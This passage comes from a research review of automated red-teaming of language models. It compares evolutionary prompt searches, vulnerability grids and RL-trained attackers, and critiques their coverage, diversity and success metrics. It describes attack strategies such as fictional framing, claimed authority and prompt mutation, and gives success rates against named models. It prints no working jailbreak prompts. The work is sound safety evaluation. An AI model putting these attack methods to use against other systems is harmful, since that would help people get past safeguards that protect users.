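Mitra's count of filled cells includes attacks that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only ambiguous responses, while Devstral complied under every strategy. The paper reports 36 filled cells "across all models", which could mean 36 for each target or 36 in total. If it means 36 for each, the most resistant and least resistant of the four targets have the same coverage.

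The empty cells are also ambiguous. A conference poster by Mitra describes them as combinations the search had not explored or the target had consistently refused. Under the published algorithm, however, a refused prompt still enters an empty cell, with a score of 0. The difference matters to a developer because 180 empty cells would be evidence that the target resists attacks only if the search had tried those combinations and the target had refused them.

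The judge was a program that looked for refusal phrases. It gave 1 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 0 for a refusal, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as a success. Mitra read 50 responses by hand and estimated that the judge had misclassified about 12% of them, mostly ambiguous redirections that it had scored as refusals. None of the 50 was a refusal scored as compliance. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%.

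That check tests whether the target refused, not whether its response was harmful. A model that misread an encoded message and gave an irrelevant reply could be counted as compliant, because the reply might contain no refusal phrase. The placeholder request also named no particular harm, so even a model that tried to comply had little basis for a harmful answer. Using a placeholder was a sensible precaution, but it makes a success weak evidence of a dangerous failure.

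The Gemma study shows how much the success rate can depend on what counts as a success. In the first version, Mitra counted every response that was not a refusal. The revised version of November 2026 also requires a judge model to label the response harmful. This lowered the success rate from 68.7% to 33.7% for Gemma 3, the most vulnerable generation, and from 33.9% to 12.3% for Gemma 4. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate fell from 100% in every generation to between 16% and 34%. Even the new figures may be somewhat high, because a larger judge model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it reviewed.

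The first paper is also one of the few to connect its map directly to human testing. Mitra argues that human testers converge on similar patterns and leave parts of the space unexplored. This may well be true, but the study included no human testers, and the paper only cites earlier work on manual red teaming. The six strategies came from jailbreaks that earlier researchers had reported. The search could discover which combinations of them worked on which model, but it could not add a seventh strategy.

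Two of the six strategies account for 59% of the archive's filled cells. Mitra takes this as a sign that those strategies have more evolutionary potential. Their prompts may also vary more in length, which would spread them over more cells.

### Indirectness and claimed authority

Munshi and colleagues use a grid with two continuous axes. The first measures how indirect a request is, from a plain question at 0 to an elaborate metaphor or hypothetical at 1. The second measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none at 0 to that of an administrator or expert at 1. A language model scores each prompt on both. Dividing each axis into 25 ranges gives 625 cells. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this search generates each prompt before assigning it to a cell.

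The search starts with 100 prompts and runs for 15,000 rounds. Half the mutations push a prompt along one of the two axes, and the rest paraphrase it, swap names, add a short adversarial string or blend it with another prompt. Two judge models score each response for ten types of harm. The highest of the ten scores becomes the prompt's fitness, which Munshi and colleagues call Alignment Deviation. A cell counts as failing if this value exceeds 0.5.

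The targets were Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini. The failing share in this table is a percentage of all 625 cells.

| Target | Filled cells | Coverage | Failing cells | Failing share | Mean score of filled cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 63.04% | 370 | 59.2% | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 36.32% | 146 | 23.4% | 0.73 | 165.8 |
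| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 72.32% | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 213.2 |

The coverage column measures how much of the map the search's prompts reached, whether or not they made the model fail, while the failing share counts only failures. Shihab and Afrin call these visitation coverage and exploit coverage and recommend reporting both. GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage of the three models, at 72%, but the search found no vulnerabilities in it.

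Even the coverage of prompts depends partly on the target's responses. The search admits a prompt to an empty cell only if the prompt scores at least 0.05. If a target responded so safely that every prompt scored 0, its map would be empty after 15,000 queries, as if nobody had tested it. Each of the 398 empty cells on GPT-OSS-20B's map could therefore be one where the target behaved well or one where the search never tried a prompt. Munshi and colleagues describe the region of indirect prompts as "largely unexplored or safe". Recording the number of attempts in each cell would distinguish the two cases.

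### Four other methods on the same grid

Munshi and colleagues gave four other methods the same budget of 15,000 queries and then placed the resulting prompts on the grid. PAIR, which Rainbow Teaming outperformed, refines prompts for one request at a time. TAP does the same but explores several branches and prunes the weak ones. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to a request. The fourth method sampled prompts at random.

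| Method | Llama-3-8B, filled | Llama-3-8B, failing | GPT-OSS-20B, filled | GPT-OSS-20B, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 33 (5.28%) | 30 | 5 (0.80%) | 3 |
| GCG | 45 (7.20%) | 173 | 217 (34.72%) | 0 |
| TAP | 261 (41.76%) | 255 | 160 (25.60%) | 68 |
| PAIR | 384 (61.44%) | 291 | 395 (63.20%) | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 (63.04%) | 370 | 227 (36.32%) | 146 |

GCG's figure of 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B is impossible, because its coverage of 7.20% is only 45 cells. The 173 may be a count of successful prompts rather than cells, but either way it can't be used to compare GCG with the other methods.

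On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR had the highest coverage but found only half as many failing cells as MAP-Elites. PAIR filled 63.20% of the grid and found 73 failing cells, while MAP-Elites filled 36.32% and found 146. Since PAIR placed prompts in 395 cells, prompts could have filled at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty.

The share of filled cells that fail is a poor way to compare searches, because a method can score well by filling very few cells. Munshi and colleagues use this share to defend their method's lower coverage, citing 64.3% compared with 18.5% for PAIR, and interpret the difference as a preference for the most informative regions. But random sampling reached 60% on GPT-OSS-20B with three failures in five cells. On Llama-3-8B it reached 91%, and TAP's 98% was higher than the 94% for MAP-Elites. The number of failing cells is a better argument for MAP-Elites, which found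 the most on both models, excluding the impossible figure for GCG.

The comparison also favours MAP-Elites because half of its mutations are designed to move prompts around this particular grid, while PAIR and TAP were built to break one request at a time, not to vary indirectness or authority. PAIR still came within ten cells of MAP-Elites on Llama-3-8B. A gap that small may be due to chance, since coverage can vary widely between runs. In a smaller test on five other models, with 3,000 queries per run, coverage for Llama 4 Maverick averaged 24.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

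### How GPT-5-Mini got a higher QD-score with no failures

The QD-score is the number of filled cells times their mean score, which is 452 × 0.472 for GPT-5-Mini and 227 × 0.730 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-Mini's mean score is below the failure threshold, but its QD-score is higher because its map has about twice as many filled cells. Munshi and colleagues seem to have expected the opposite, because they write that GPT-5-Mini had the lowest QD-score of the three models, although GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest in their table.

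Counting only failing cells reverses the order. On GPT-OSS-20B, the 81 filled cells that did not fail contributed at most 0.5 points each, or 40.5 in total, so the 146 failing cells account for at least 125 of the 165.8 points. On GPT-5-Mini, failing cells contributed nothing.

However, this correction depends heavily on the threshold. No cell for GPT-5-Mini scored above 0.50, but the average was 0.472, so most cells were close to 0.50. If the threshold were 0.4, at least 324 of the 452 cells would count as failing, since the scores of all 452 could not otherwise add up to 213.2. The ceiling of 0.50 may come from the scoring rule. Munshi and colleagues give equal weight to the judges' votes and to the average of their probabilities. If the score is a plain average of the two, a response that neither judge votes unsafe cannot score above 0.5, however high the judges' probabilities are. Human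 reviewers could check whether these responses are harmless, and Munshi and colleagues list human validation as a next step.

Plotting coverage at every threshold is more informative. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning (2022)* calls this plot an archive profile. The curve starts at the total coverage and falls to zero at the highest score in the archive, and the area under it is proportional to the QD-score. Two archives with the same QD-score can have very different profiles. GPT-5-Mini's curve would start at 72%, stay high until somewhere past 0.4, and drop to zero by 0.5. GPT-OSS-20B's would start at 36% and still be at 23% at the threshold. A reader could then choose a threshold and see how much the answer depends on it.

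The QD-score also doesn't correct for chance in the stored scores. The targets in this study answered with some randomness, so a prompt may keep its cell because of one unlucky response. Robotics researchers have the same problem with noisy simulations. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone (2023)* corrects the QD-score by using each candidate's expected score, and measures the probability that a candidate falls in the same cell when tested again. That probability would be useful here too, because a language model might assign the same prompt to a different cell the next time it reads it.

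### How the choice of cells changes the result

The number of cells can change which method looks best, as well as the coverage percentage. *Differentiable Quality Diversity (2021)* compared search algorithms on a standard mathematical problem, first on a 100 by 100 grid and then on a 500 by 500 grid. On the finer grid, the algorithm CMA-ME outperformed both versions of MAP-Elites, because the coarse grid had limited its performance. Munshi and colleagues compare their five methods at a single resolution, so it's unclear whether PAIR and MAP-Elites would keep their rankings on a 10 by 10 grid.

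The way a model scores prompts may also limit how much of the grid a search can fill. Language models often give round numbers when asked for a score between 0 and 1. Each range on Munshi and colleagues' axes is 0.04 wide, so a model that used only multiples of 0.05 would never place a prompt in the ranges starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The search could then fill at most 21 × 21 = 441 cells, or 71% of the grid. The fullest map in the study has 452 filled cells, slightly more than this limit.

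The scorer's preference for round numbers might also explain why the maps for all three models have narrow horizontal bands where the failure score changes abruptly. Munshi and colleagues suggest instead that models recognise authority in discrete steps, which would matter for designing defences. On Llama-3-8B, the bands lie at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of the four ranges that a scorer using round numbers would skip. The bands could be gaps in the data that the plotting software smoothed over. This is a conjecture, and the 452 filled cells show that the scorer did not always use multiples of 0.05, but checking the raw scores would settle it. If it is right, a 20 by 20 grid would remove the gaps and probably raise the coverage without any new prompts.

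Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed measures of quality and diversity that don't need cells, which would avoid these effects of resolution. ToxSearch-S also avoids a fixed grid by letting the search form its own groups of prompts. Both approaches still require someone to decide which features of a prompt matter.

### The cells that the search missed

Shihab and Afrin prove that high coverage alone does not limit how severe the remaining failures can be. A developer could find and repair the failures in 96% of the cells and still be left with a severe one. In their counterexample, all cells are equally severe, so repairing every cell but one leaves the worst remaining failure as severe as before.

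They also tried this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest set to 1. They explored the grid with MAP-Elites, then treated every cell it had visited as repaired. The worst remaining cell had a severity of 0.95 at both 55% and 82% coverage, and 0.62 at 96%. Coverage does limit the average severity and the share of cells that remain unrepaired, which may be enough for some purposes, but a single severe cell can still matter.

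A guarantee about the worst case needs an assumption about how quickly severity changes between similar attacks. Suppose none of the attacks a developer tested has a severity above ε after the repair. Let r be the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and let L be the most that severity can change per unit of distance. Then no attack can have a severity above ε + L × r. This bound is useful only if L and r are small, and nobody knows either for natural-language prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues found failing and safe cells side by side and concluded that small changes to a prompt could switch the model between safe and failing behavior. If so, L is large for this model, and a safe result in one cell is weak evidence that the next cell is safe.

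### One basin or 370 failures

Munshi and colleagues describe the 370 failing cells on Llama-3-8B as distinct "vulnerability niches", but they also describe the model's entire map as a single attraction basin, by which they mean a connected region where varied prompts lead to similar failures. These descriptions are in tension, because if the prompts in neighbouring cells fail in the same way, the map contains one failure measured at 370 combinations of indirectness and authority.

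The basin interpretation is probably the more useful of the two. The map suggests that the wording of a request hardly mattered on Llama-3-8B, which a developer could not learn from a list of 370 successful prompts. The model failed on direct and indirect requests, with and without claims of authority, so patching one style of prompt would leave most of the problem in place. On GPT-OSS-20B, the failures cluster among fairly direct requests with little claimed authority and along the edge where claimed authority is highest. A developer could start with those regions and rerun the map after a repair to see whether they had shrunk.

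It is harder to tell whether a connected region has a single cause, because the map doesn't show the type of harm. Each score is the highest of ten, so a prompt about fraud and one about self-harm can appear next to each other and look like the same failure. A cell can also leave out lower-scoring prompts that succeeded for other reasons, so the number of failure classes could be higher or lower than the number of failing cells.

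In Shihab and Afrin's study of reward models, the larger run on one model recorded 44 failures in ten cells of the grid, with edits that differed in type and size. Most of the strongest failures seemed to work by deceiving the model with confident but empty checking steps. To test this, Shihab and Afrin ran a second search with two kinds of harmless filler and three kinds of plain corruption, such as dropping a step. Every edit also changed the final answer to a wrong one. All 47 failures in this search came from the filler, so the deception had been unnecessary. The model averaged its scores over all steps, so any filler that scored above the average raised the overall score.

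If that explanation is right, using the lowest step score as the overall score, instead of the average, should fix the problem, because adding steps can then never raise the score. With this change, the same search found one failure instead of 44. On harder problems, 19 of 41 failures remained, though the largest was less than a tenth as severe as before. Still, ten failing cells turned out to contain mostly one class of failure. It took a controlled experiment to establish this, and a higher coverage figure would not have helped.

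Nobody has done the equivalent for the language-model maps, but there are some clues. The most frequent words in Munshi and colleagues' successful prompts point to fictional framing and claims of professional standing, both well-known attack classes long before 2026. They also tested three defences on Llama-3-8B. Of the cells that had failed without a defence, 76.5% still failed with a filter for improbable text, 70.0% with automatic paraphrasing of the prompt, and 27.3% with a defence they label "constitutional". Some of the cells that no longer counted as failing were empty in the new map, so they weren't shown to be safe. Even so, if one defence can remove most of the failing cells, many of them probably share a mechanism. Sorting the cells by which defences they survive would be a simple first step towards grouping them into classes.

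## ToxSearch-S, which lets the search form its own groups of prompts

Rainbow Teaming and both vulnerability maps used grids whose features people chose in advance. ToxSearch-S instead sorts similar prompts into groups called species while it runs, and uses these groups to decide which prompts become parents. A new kind of prompt can form its own species even if nobody has named that kind of attack.

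Onkar Shelar and Travis Desell of the Rochester Institute of Technology built the system in stages. Their *ToxSearch* (2025) evolved prompts in a single population without groups. They added groups, called species, in January 2026. In November, their *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) compared four ways of forming species. The comparison matters for coverage because the four methods produced very different numbers of species from the same prompts.

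### How species guide the choice of parents

A language model rewrites parent prompts into new ones, the target responds, and a moderation model from OpenAI scores the response. The rewriting methods include paraphrase, negation, deliberate typing errors, translation into another language and back, and crossover between parents. The prompt's fitness is this score, reduced by 15% if the response looks like a refusal.

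After each generation, the program places the new prompts in species and chooses the next parents in one of three ways.

- Normally, it takes two parents from one randomly chosen species.
- If average fitness has stopped rising, it combines the best prompt of the best species with two others from the same species.
- If the best score has not improved for five generations, it takes one prompt from each of three species.

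A species is no longer used for breeding once it has supplied parents seven times without improving its own best score. Species protect weaker families of prompts, as cells do in MAP-Elites.

### Two measures of how different prompts are

Forming species requires a measure of difference between prompts. Shelar and Desell tried two, each running from 0 to 1.

Embedding distance uses a small language model called MiniLM to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, which defines a direction in space. The distance between two prompts is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their directions. Prompts about the same subject usually have similar directions, so the distance between them is small.

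Entailment distance measures how far two prompts are from entailing each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used entailment to group a model's answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other as answers to the same question, so they count as one answer. Shelar and Desell applied the test to prompts. A model takes prompts p and q in both orders and estimates the probability P that the first entails the second. The distance is 1 − ½[P(p→q) + P(q→p)], which is small only if each prompt appears to entail the other.

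This test probably doesn't suit prompts. Answers make claims, but many prompts are questions or requests, which are neither true nor false, so it's unclear what it would mean for one to entail another. Even with answers, applying the test takes judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although the exact day probably didn't matter to the question.

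### Leaders and chains

Shelar and Desell also tried two rules for using distances to group prompts into species. Under leader grouping, the highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader, and a new prompt joins the species if it is close enough to the leader. Two nearby prompts that belong to no species can start one. Under density grouping, a prompt with enough close neighbours links to them, and all the prompts reachable through a chain of these links form one species.

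Four harmless questions show how a chain can join unrelated prompts:

1. How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?
2. How do I sharpen a pencil?
3. How do I sharpen a pencil drawing?
4. How do I sharpen a blurry photo?

Suppose each question is 0.08 from the next, all other pairs are at least 0.15 apart, and prompts within 0.10 count as close. If one close neighbour is enough to make a link, density grouping puts all four questions in one species, even though the knife and photo questions are unrelated. Leader grouping gives two species if the questions rank by score in the order listed. The pencil question joins the knife question, but the drawing question is too far from the knife question and starts a second species, which the photo question joins.

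### One archive, between 1 and 488 species

Before running new searches, Shelar and Desell applied the four combinations to 3,139 prompts from five earlier runs. The table gives the results at the settings they chose for the later test, with a distance threshold of 0.10.

| Distance | Grouping rule | Species | Prompts in no species | Largest species, share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
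|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding | Density | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment | Leader | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment | Density | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

To find prompts placed in a species on another topic, the researchers traced each prompt to the starting prompts it descended from, compared it with the starting prompts using a separate embedding model, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand. Density grouping misplaced 39 of 2,358 grouped prompts when it used embedding distance, and 1,549 of 1,921 when it used entailment distance.

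The difference comes from chains of close pairs. Entailment distance produced fewer close pairs than embedding distance (0.26% of all pairs, compared with 0.49%), but they linked 61% of the archive into one connected group, compared with 11% for embedding distance. Loosening the entailment threshold to 0.30 made the number of close pairs roughly equal, but the largest species still held 96% of the grouped prompts.

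However, part of the gap between 167 species and 10 comes from the minimum neighbourhood size in density grouping, which was two prompts with embedding distance and five with entailment distance, counting the prompt itself. With a minimum of two for both, embedding distance gives 167 species and entailment distance gives 86. The counts fall to 89 and 10 when the minimum is five for both.

The threshold has an even larger effect. With embedding distance and a neighbourhood of two, density grouping finds 237 species at a threshold of 0.05, 83 at 0.15, 20 at 0.20, 5 at 0.25 and 1 at 0.30. Across all the settings that Shelar and Desell tried, the same archive yields from 1 to 488 species. The count also changes slightly with how the program runs. Adding the prompts one at a time gave the 10 species in the table, while clustering them all at once with the same settings gave 13.

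The off-topic figures help rule out nonsensical groupings, but they measure subject matter, and a failure class depends on mechanism. The 167 fairly tidy species are therefore not 167 classes of failure. False-premise questions about science and sport belong to one failure class, yet this check would treat them as different topics, and a species made up entirely of prompts about fraud could contain several mechanisms.

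### The live test

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompt evaluations per run, alongside a baseline without species. Every run began with the same 50 prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as both the prompt rewriter and the target. The main measure was the mean fitness of the 50 highest-scoring prompts from each run. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

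| Distance | Grouping rule | Top-50 fitness | Species | Species with a prompt scoring at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Density | 0.80 | 55 | 3 |
| Entailment | Density | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 2 |
| Entailment | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 2 |
| None | None | 0.60 | none | none |

Density grouping looks better than leader grouping, but ten runs are too few to be sure. Its estimated advantage was 0.050 with embedding distance (95% interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with entailment distance (95% interval −0.004 to 0.315). Both intervals include zero, though the second barely does. Shelar and Desell give intervals only for these comparisons between grouping rules, not for the gap between 0.80 and the baseline's 0.60, so that gap is suggestive at most. Leader grouping also retires some prompts from breeding when a species gets too large or its leader changes,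 but density grouping does not, so its higher scores could come from having more parents to choose from.

The number of species is a poor indicator of how well a search did. Entailment distance with density grouping tied for the highest fitness but had a median of two species. Four of its ten runs ended with only one, so keeping different families of prompts apart can hardly explain its success.

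Species also failed to preserve variety among the best prompts. The average distance between the top 50, measured with a separate embedding model, fell in every configuration as the search progressed. Neither grouping rule reliably slowed the fall more than the other, since the intervals for the difference between them again included zero. Some decline is likely whenever a measure follows the highest scorers, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports a similar loss in attackers trained by reinforcement learning. But species were meant mainly to prevent such a loss. Most species scored poorly, so a search could keep dozens of them while its best prompts grew more alike. With embedding distance and density grouping, only 3 of 55 species in a typical run had a prompt that scored 0.8 or more. A species count, like a count of filled cells, includes groups in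 which the target hardly failed.

The two configurations that tied at 0.80 differed in how varied their highest-scoring prompts were. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, embedding distance with density grouping produced 21 species with 20 topic labels. Density grouping with entailment distance left 70 such prompts outside any species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 were associated with a single starting prompt about attacking databases. When Shelar and Desell inspected one run, they found reworded versions of the same few requests. A developer would learn much more from the 21 species, but the fitness score of 0.80 doesn't reflect this difference.

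### Different text, same behaviour

Both distances compare only the text of the prompts. Shelar and Desell acknowledge that prompts close together in embedding space may not produce the same behaviour, and that entailment distance does not establish that two prompts produce different behaviour. This matters for counting failures, because prompts with very different wording can make the target fail for the same reason. Typing errors change much of a request's text but usually not its meaning, while a single negation can reverse the meaning. One supposed synonym replacement in the study changed "vaccinated" to "pollute" in a question about measles. The distance between the two versions would measure how much the text had changed, but not whether the change had exposed a new weakness in the target.

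*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, made the stronger claim that species divide the space into "behaviorally differentiated niches rather than superficial lexical variants". The distance in that version did include behaviour, giving a weight of 0.7 to the embedding distance between prompts and 0.3 to the difference between responses on eight moderation scores. The evidence came from five runs, in which species were well separated in embedding space and some had higher toxicity scores than others. However, the separation is unsurprising because embeddings had largely determined the groups, and the different toxicity scores could mean that one mechanism worked better on some topics than on others.

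Figures from the next paper suggest that responses barely affected the groups. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) used the same weights to measure the distances between 100 starting prompts. The median difference was 0.434 for the prompts and 0.022 for the responses, or about 0.304 and 0.007 after weighting, so the responses contributed roughly 2% of a typical distance. They may contribute more later in a search, when some responses are toxic and others are not.

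The same 100 prompts formed no species when the responses had no weight, then 2, 4, 7, 10 and 5 species as that weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The count changed mostly because the responses differed so little that giving them more weight shrank nearly all the distances, while the threshold stayed at 0.25. Searches that divided the work among four parallel processes also ended with more species than those that used one, but they didn't reliably find more toxic responses.

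Measures of variety can also disagree about which search is more diverse. In the June paper, Shelar and Desell compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus, which keeps many prompts in each cell of a fixed grid. The 50 most toxic prompts from RainbowPlus were further apart on average, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters. The two measures can differ because scattering prompts widely raises the average distance, while the cluster count depends on prompts forming tight groups. Wang and colleagues found a further mismatch, between variety in embeddings and variety in labelled kinds of attack. An attacker trained for embedding diversity filled 74% to 80% of the cells in their grid of risks and styles, compared with 96% to 98% for attackers trained on the cells themselves. Training on the cells gave an obvious advantage on this measure, but the result shows that variety in embeddings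 did not fully translate into variety of risk and style.

### Grouping failures by what happened

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead grouped 1,253 difficult test items mainly by which of 18 models failed them, giving the text only a small weight. This produced 25 groups and left 3% of items ungrouped, while grouping by text alone produced 15 groups and left 45% ungrouped. Saban concludes that the pattern of failures carries more information than the wording. However, the number of groups ranged from 8 to 25 depending on the relative weight of text and failures. The same models may also fail two unrelated questions simply because both are hard, so a shared pattern of failures doesn't prove a shared cause.

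In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to grouping by mechanism. They studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A language model explained what went wrong in each failure, and the system grouped failures with similar explanations. When it relied only on links between pairs, chains again joined too many failures together, and one of the 23 groups contained 650 of the 961 failures. Huang and colleagues then required the average similarity within each group to exceed, by a set margin, the similarity between any member and any outsider. The same failures now formed 505 groups, and a model judge agreed with the assignment of new failures 91.8% of the time, up from 78.0%. A similar rule might keep prompts about knives and prompts about photos in separate species.

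Huang and colleagues also tested explanations for failures by building new tasks that kept the suspected cause but changed the subject, data or output format, then running the same agent on them. For 48 of the 119 explanations, the error did not recur in any new task. Only 20 met their standard for a recurring behaviour, which required the error to appear in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. For another 26, the error recurred less often, and 25 had too few new tasks to judge. If prompts behave similarly, many groups that look like separate weaknesses will be specific to a particular wording or task. ToxSearch-S could run the same kind of test on the best prompt in each species, keeping the suspected mechanism and changing everything else.

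Without such tests, a count of groups should be reported with the settings that produced it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) takes the large number of clusters for Llama 3.1 8B as a sign that its failure modes are varied. But a model that fails more often gives the clustering more failures to divide, so the number of clusters could rise even if the number of mechanisms doesn't. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) reports such counts better, giving the number of failure clusters at three similarity thresholds. As the threshold tightens from 0.95 to 0.99, the count rises from 11,659 to 12,638 for its best method and from 5,910 to 6,590 for the strongest older method. The ranking is the same at all three thresholds, which supports the comparison between methods but doesn't show that there are 12,638 distinct faults.

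### Whether new classes can appear without a grid

Shelar and Desell argued in June that their search can discover new harmful niches, while a grid can only fill categories that already exist. The design allows the search to discover new niches, but the experiments don't show it doing so.

The 50 starting prompts in the November study came from four published datasets of harmful or sensitive questions, so people had already identified those topics. Most of the rewriting methods rephrase a request or combine two. The topic labels also depend on the starting prompts. Shelar and Desell say that their topic coverage is not an inventory of all possible topics and does not measure differences in behaviour. Their hand review of the earlier archive allowed for novel topics, but a new topic can involve a familiar mechanism.

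ToxSearch-S took its fitness score from a single moderation category, which measures how far a response helps with illicit acts. A prompt that exposed a different real failure, such as hate speech or a confidently false answer, could score close to 0, and the search would then be unlikely to keep breeding from it. ToxSearch-S therefore still depends on human choices, as a grid does, because people choose the starting prompts, the distance measure, the threshold and the score.

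A new class could also be hard to notice if it appeared. A prompt that used a new mechanism in familiar words would join an existing species. One in unfamiliar words would stay outside every species, among many others, until the search produced another prompt close to it. At the end of the live runs, the median share of prompts outside every species was between 32% and 63%, depending on the configuration. As in the Rainbow Teaming experiments, nobody checked the high-scoring prompts against a record of known attacks or compared the search with human testers.

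## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and the loss of variety as success rises

Evolutionary search improves a set of prompts without changing the model that rewrites them. The main alternative is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. A judge scores the response to each prompt, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored high. The trained attacker can then write thousands of new prompts without further search, but they tend to be much more alike than the ones it wrote at the start of training.

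### Why a reward for success favours repetition

Suppose false-premise questions fool a target 90% of the time and trick-arithmetic questions fool it 80%. An attacker that asks false-premise questions with probability p, and trick-arithmetic questions otherwise, has an expected reward of 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p). The reward is highest when p = 1, so any use of trick-arithmetic questions lowers it, even though they work nearly as well. If both kinds worked equally well, every mix would earn the same reward, and the attacker could still drift towards one kind by chance.

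OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured both extremes against GPT-4 Turbo in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Attackers trained only for success, with a penalty on length, succeeded 96% of the time but scored only 0.02 for diversity on an embedding-based measure. An attacker given an example instead of this training scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded 1% of the time.

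*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss with GRPO, a newer training method. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same harmful request, and training adjusts the attacker according to each prompt's advantage, (r − mean)/σ, where r is the prompt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation σ are taken over the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 prompts succeed and success earns 1, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success gets the same advantage whether it repeats an old trick or uses a new one.

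Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker succeeded on about 90% of requests against GPT-4.1, but the method tended to settle on a few framings. They tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its words a great deal within the same fictional scenario, so they conclude that training probably needs a reward for new strategies.

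The loss of variety may also make the attacks less useful for training a target to resist attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target alongside the attacker, which reduced the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a set of jailbreaks in other styles, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, and they suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may be the reason. Their proposed remedies include training the attacker against a varied pool of defenders, as the GPT-Red system in the next section does.

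### Attack Diversity Retention in three runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava of Microsoft tracked the loss of variety from one attacker update to the next. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model called the defender because it was also being trained. Each round began with two attacker updates. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The defender then learned to refuse a sample of the attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, or 24 attacker updates.

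After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 evaluation requests, which Tava calls behaviours. Tava tested these on the original defender, so changes in the defender did not affect the success rates. The measure of variety is Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the mean embedding distance between the attacks for behaviour b after update u, d_b(0) is the same distance for the untrained attacker, and the sums run over the behaviours. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its original variety, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Behaviours whose attacks varied more at the start count more. If the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.15 for one behaviour and stays at 0.10 for another, ADR is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63, although the average of the two ratios is 0.75.

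The success gain in this table is the rise in the share of behaviours for which the attacker's first attempt worked.

| Run | Early high in ADR | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | First-attempt success, start to round 12 | Success gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 to 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.00 to 0.77 | 0.77 |

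All three attackers lost more than a third of their variety while becoming far more successful. In two runs, variety rose first, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. These early peaks may be mostly chance, since the runs differed widely then and agreed closely by the end. But Run 1 still had an ADR of 1.08 at round 4, when its first attempts already succeeded on 42% of behaviours. A developer who saved the attacker at that point would have one that was moderately successful and had kept its variety.

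There were only three runs, all using the same 26 behaviours. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing the results of update 22, when variety was clearly below the 0.75 threshold in every run, though budget also influenced the decision. ADR fluctuates, and in Run 1 it had climbed from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss of variety. The paper therefore treats its confidence intervals as nominal.

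Length accounts for part of the fall. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks were already closer together in embedding space before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and the interval for every run extended above 0.75.

Runs with almost the same ADR can also produce very different sets of attacks, as Runs 1 and 3 did. At the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of the successful attacks in Run 1 and 32% in Run 3, where three other families accounted for between 17% and 30% each. The family labels came from an automatic comparison with seven short descriptions, and nobody checked them by hand, but labelling error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

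### Where the narrowing begins

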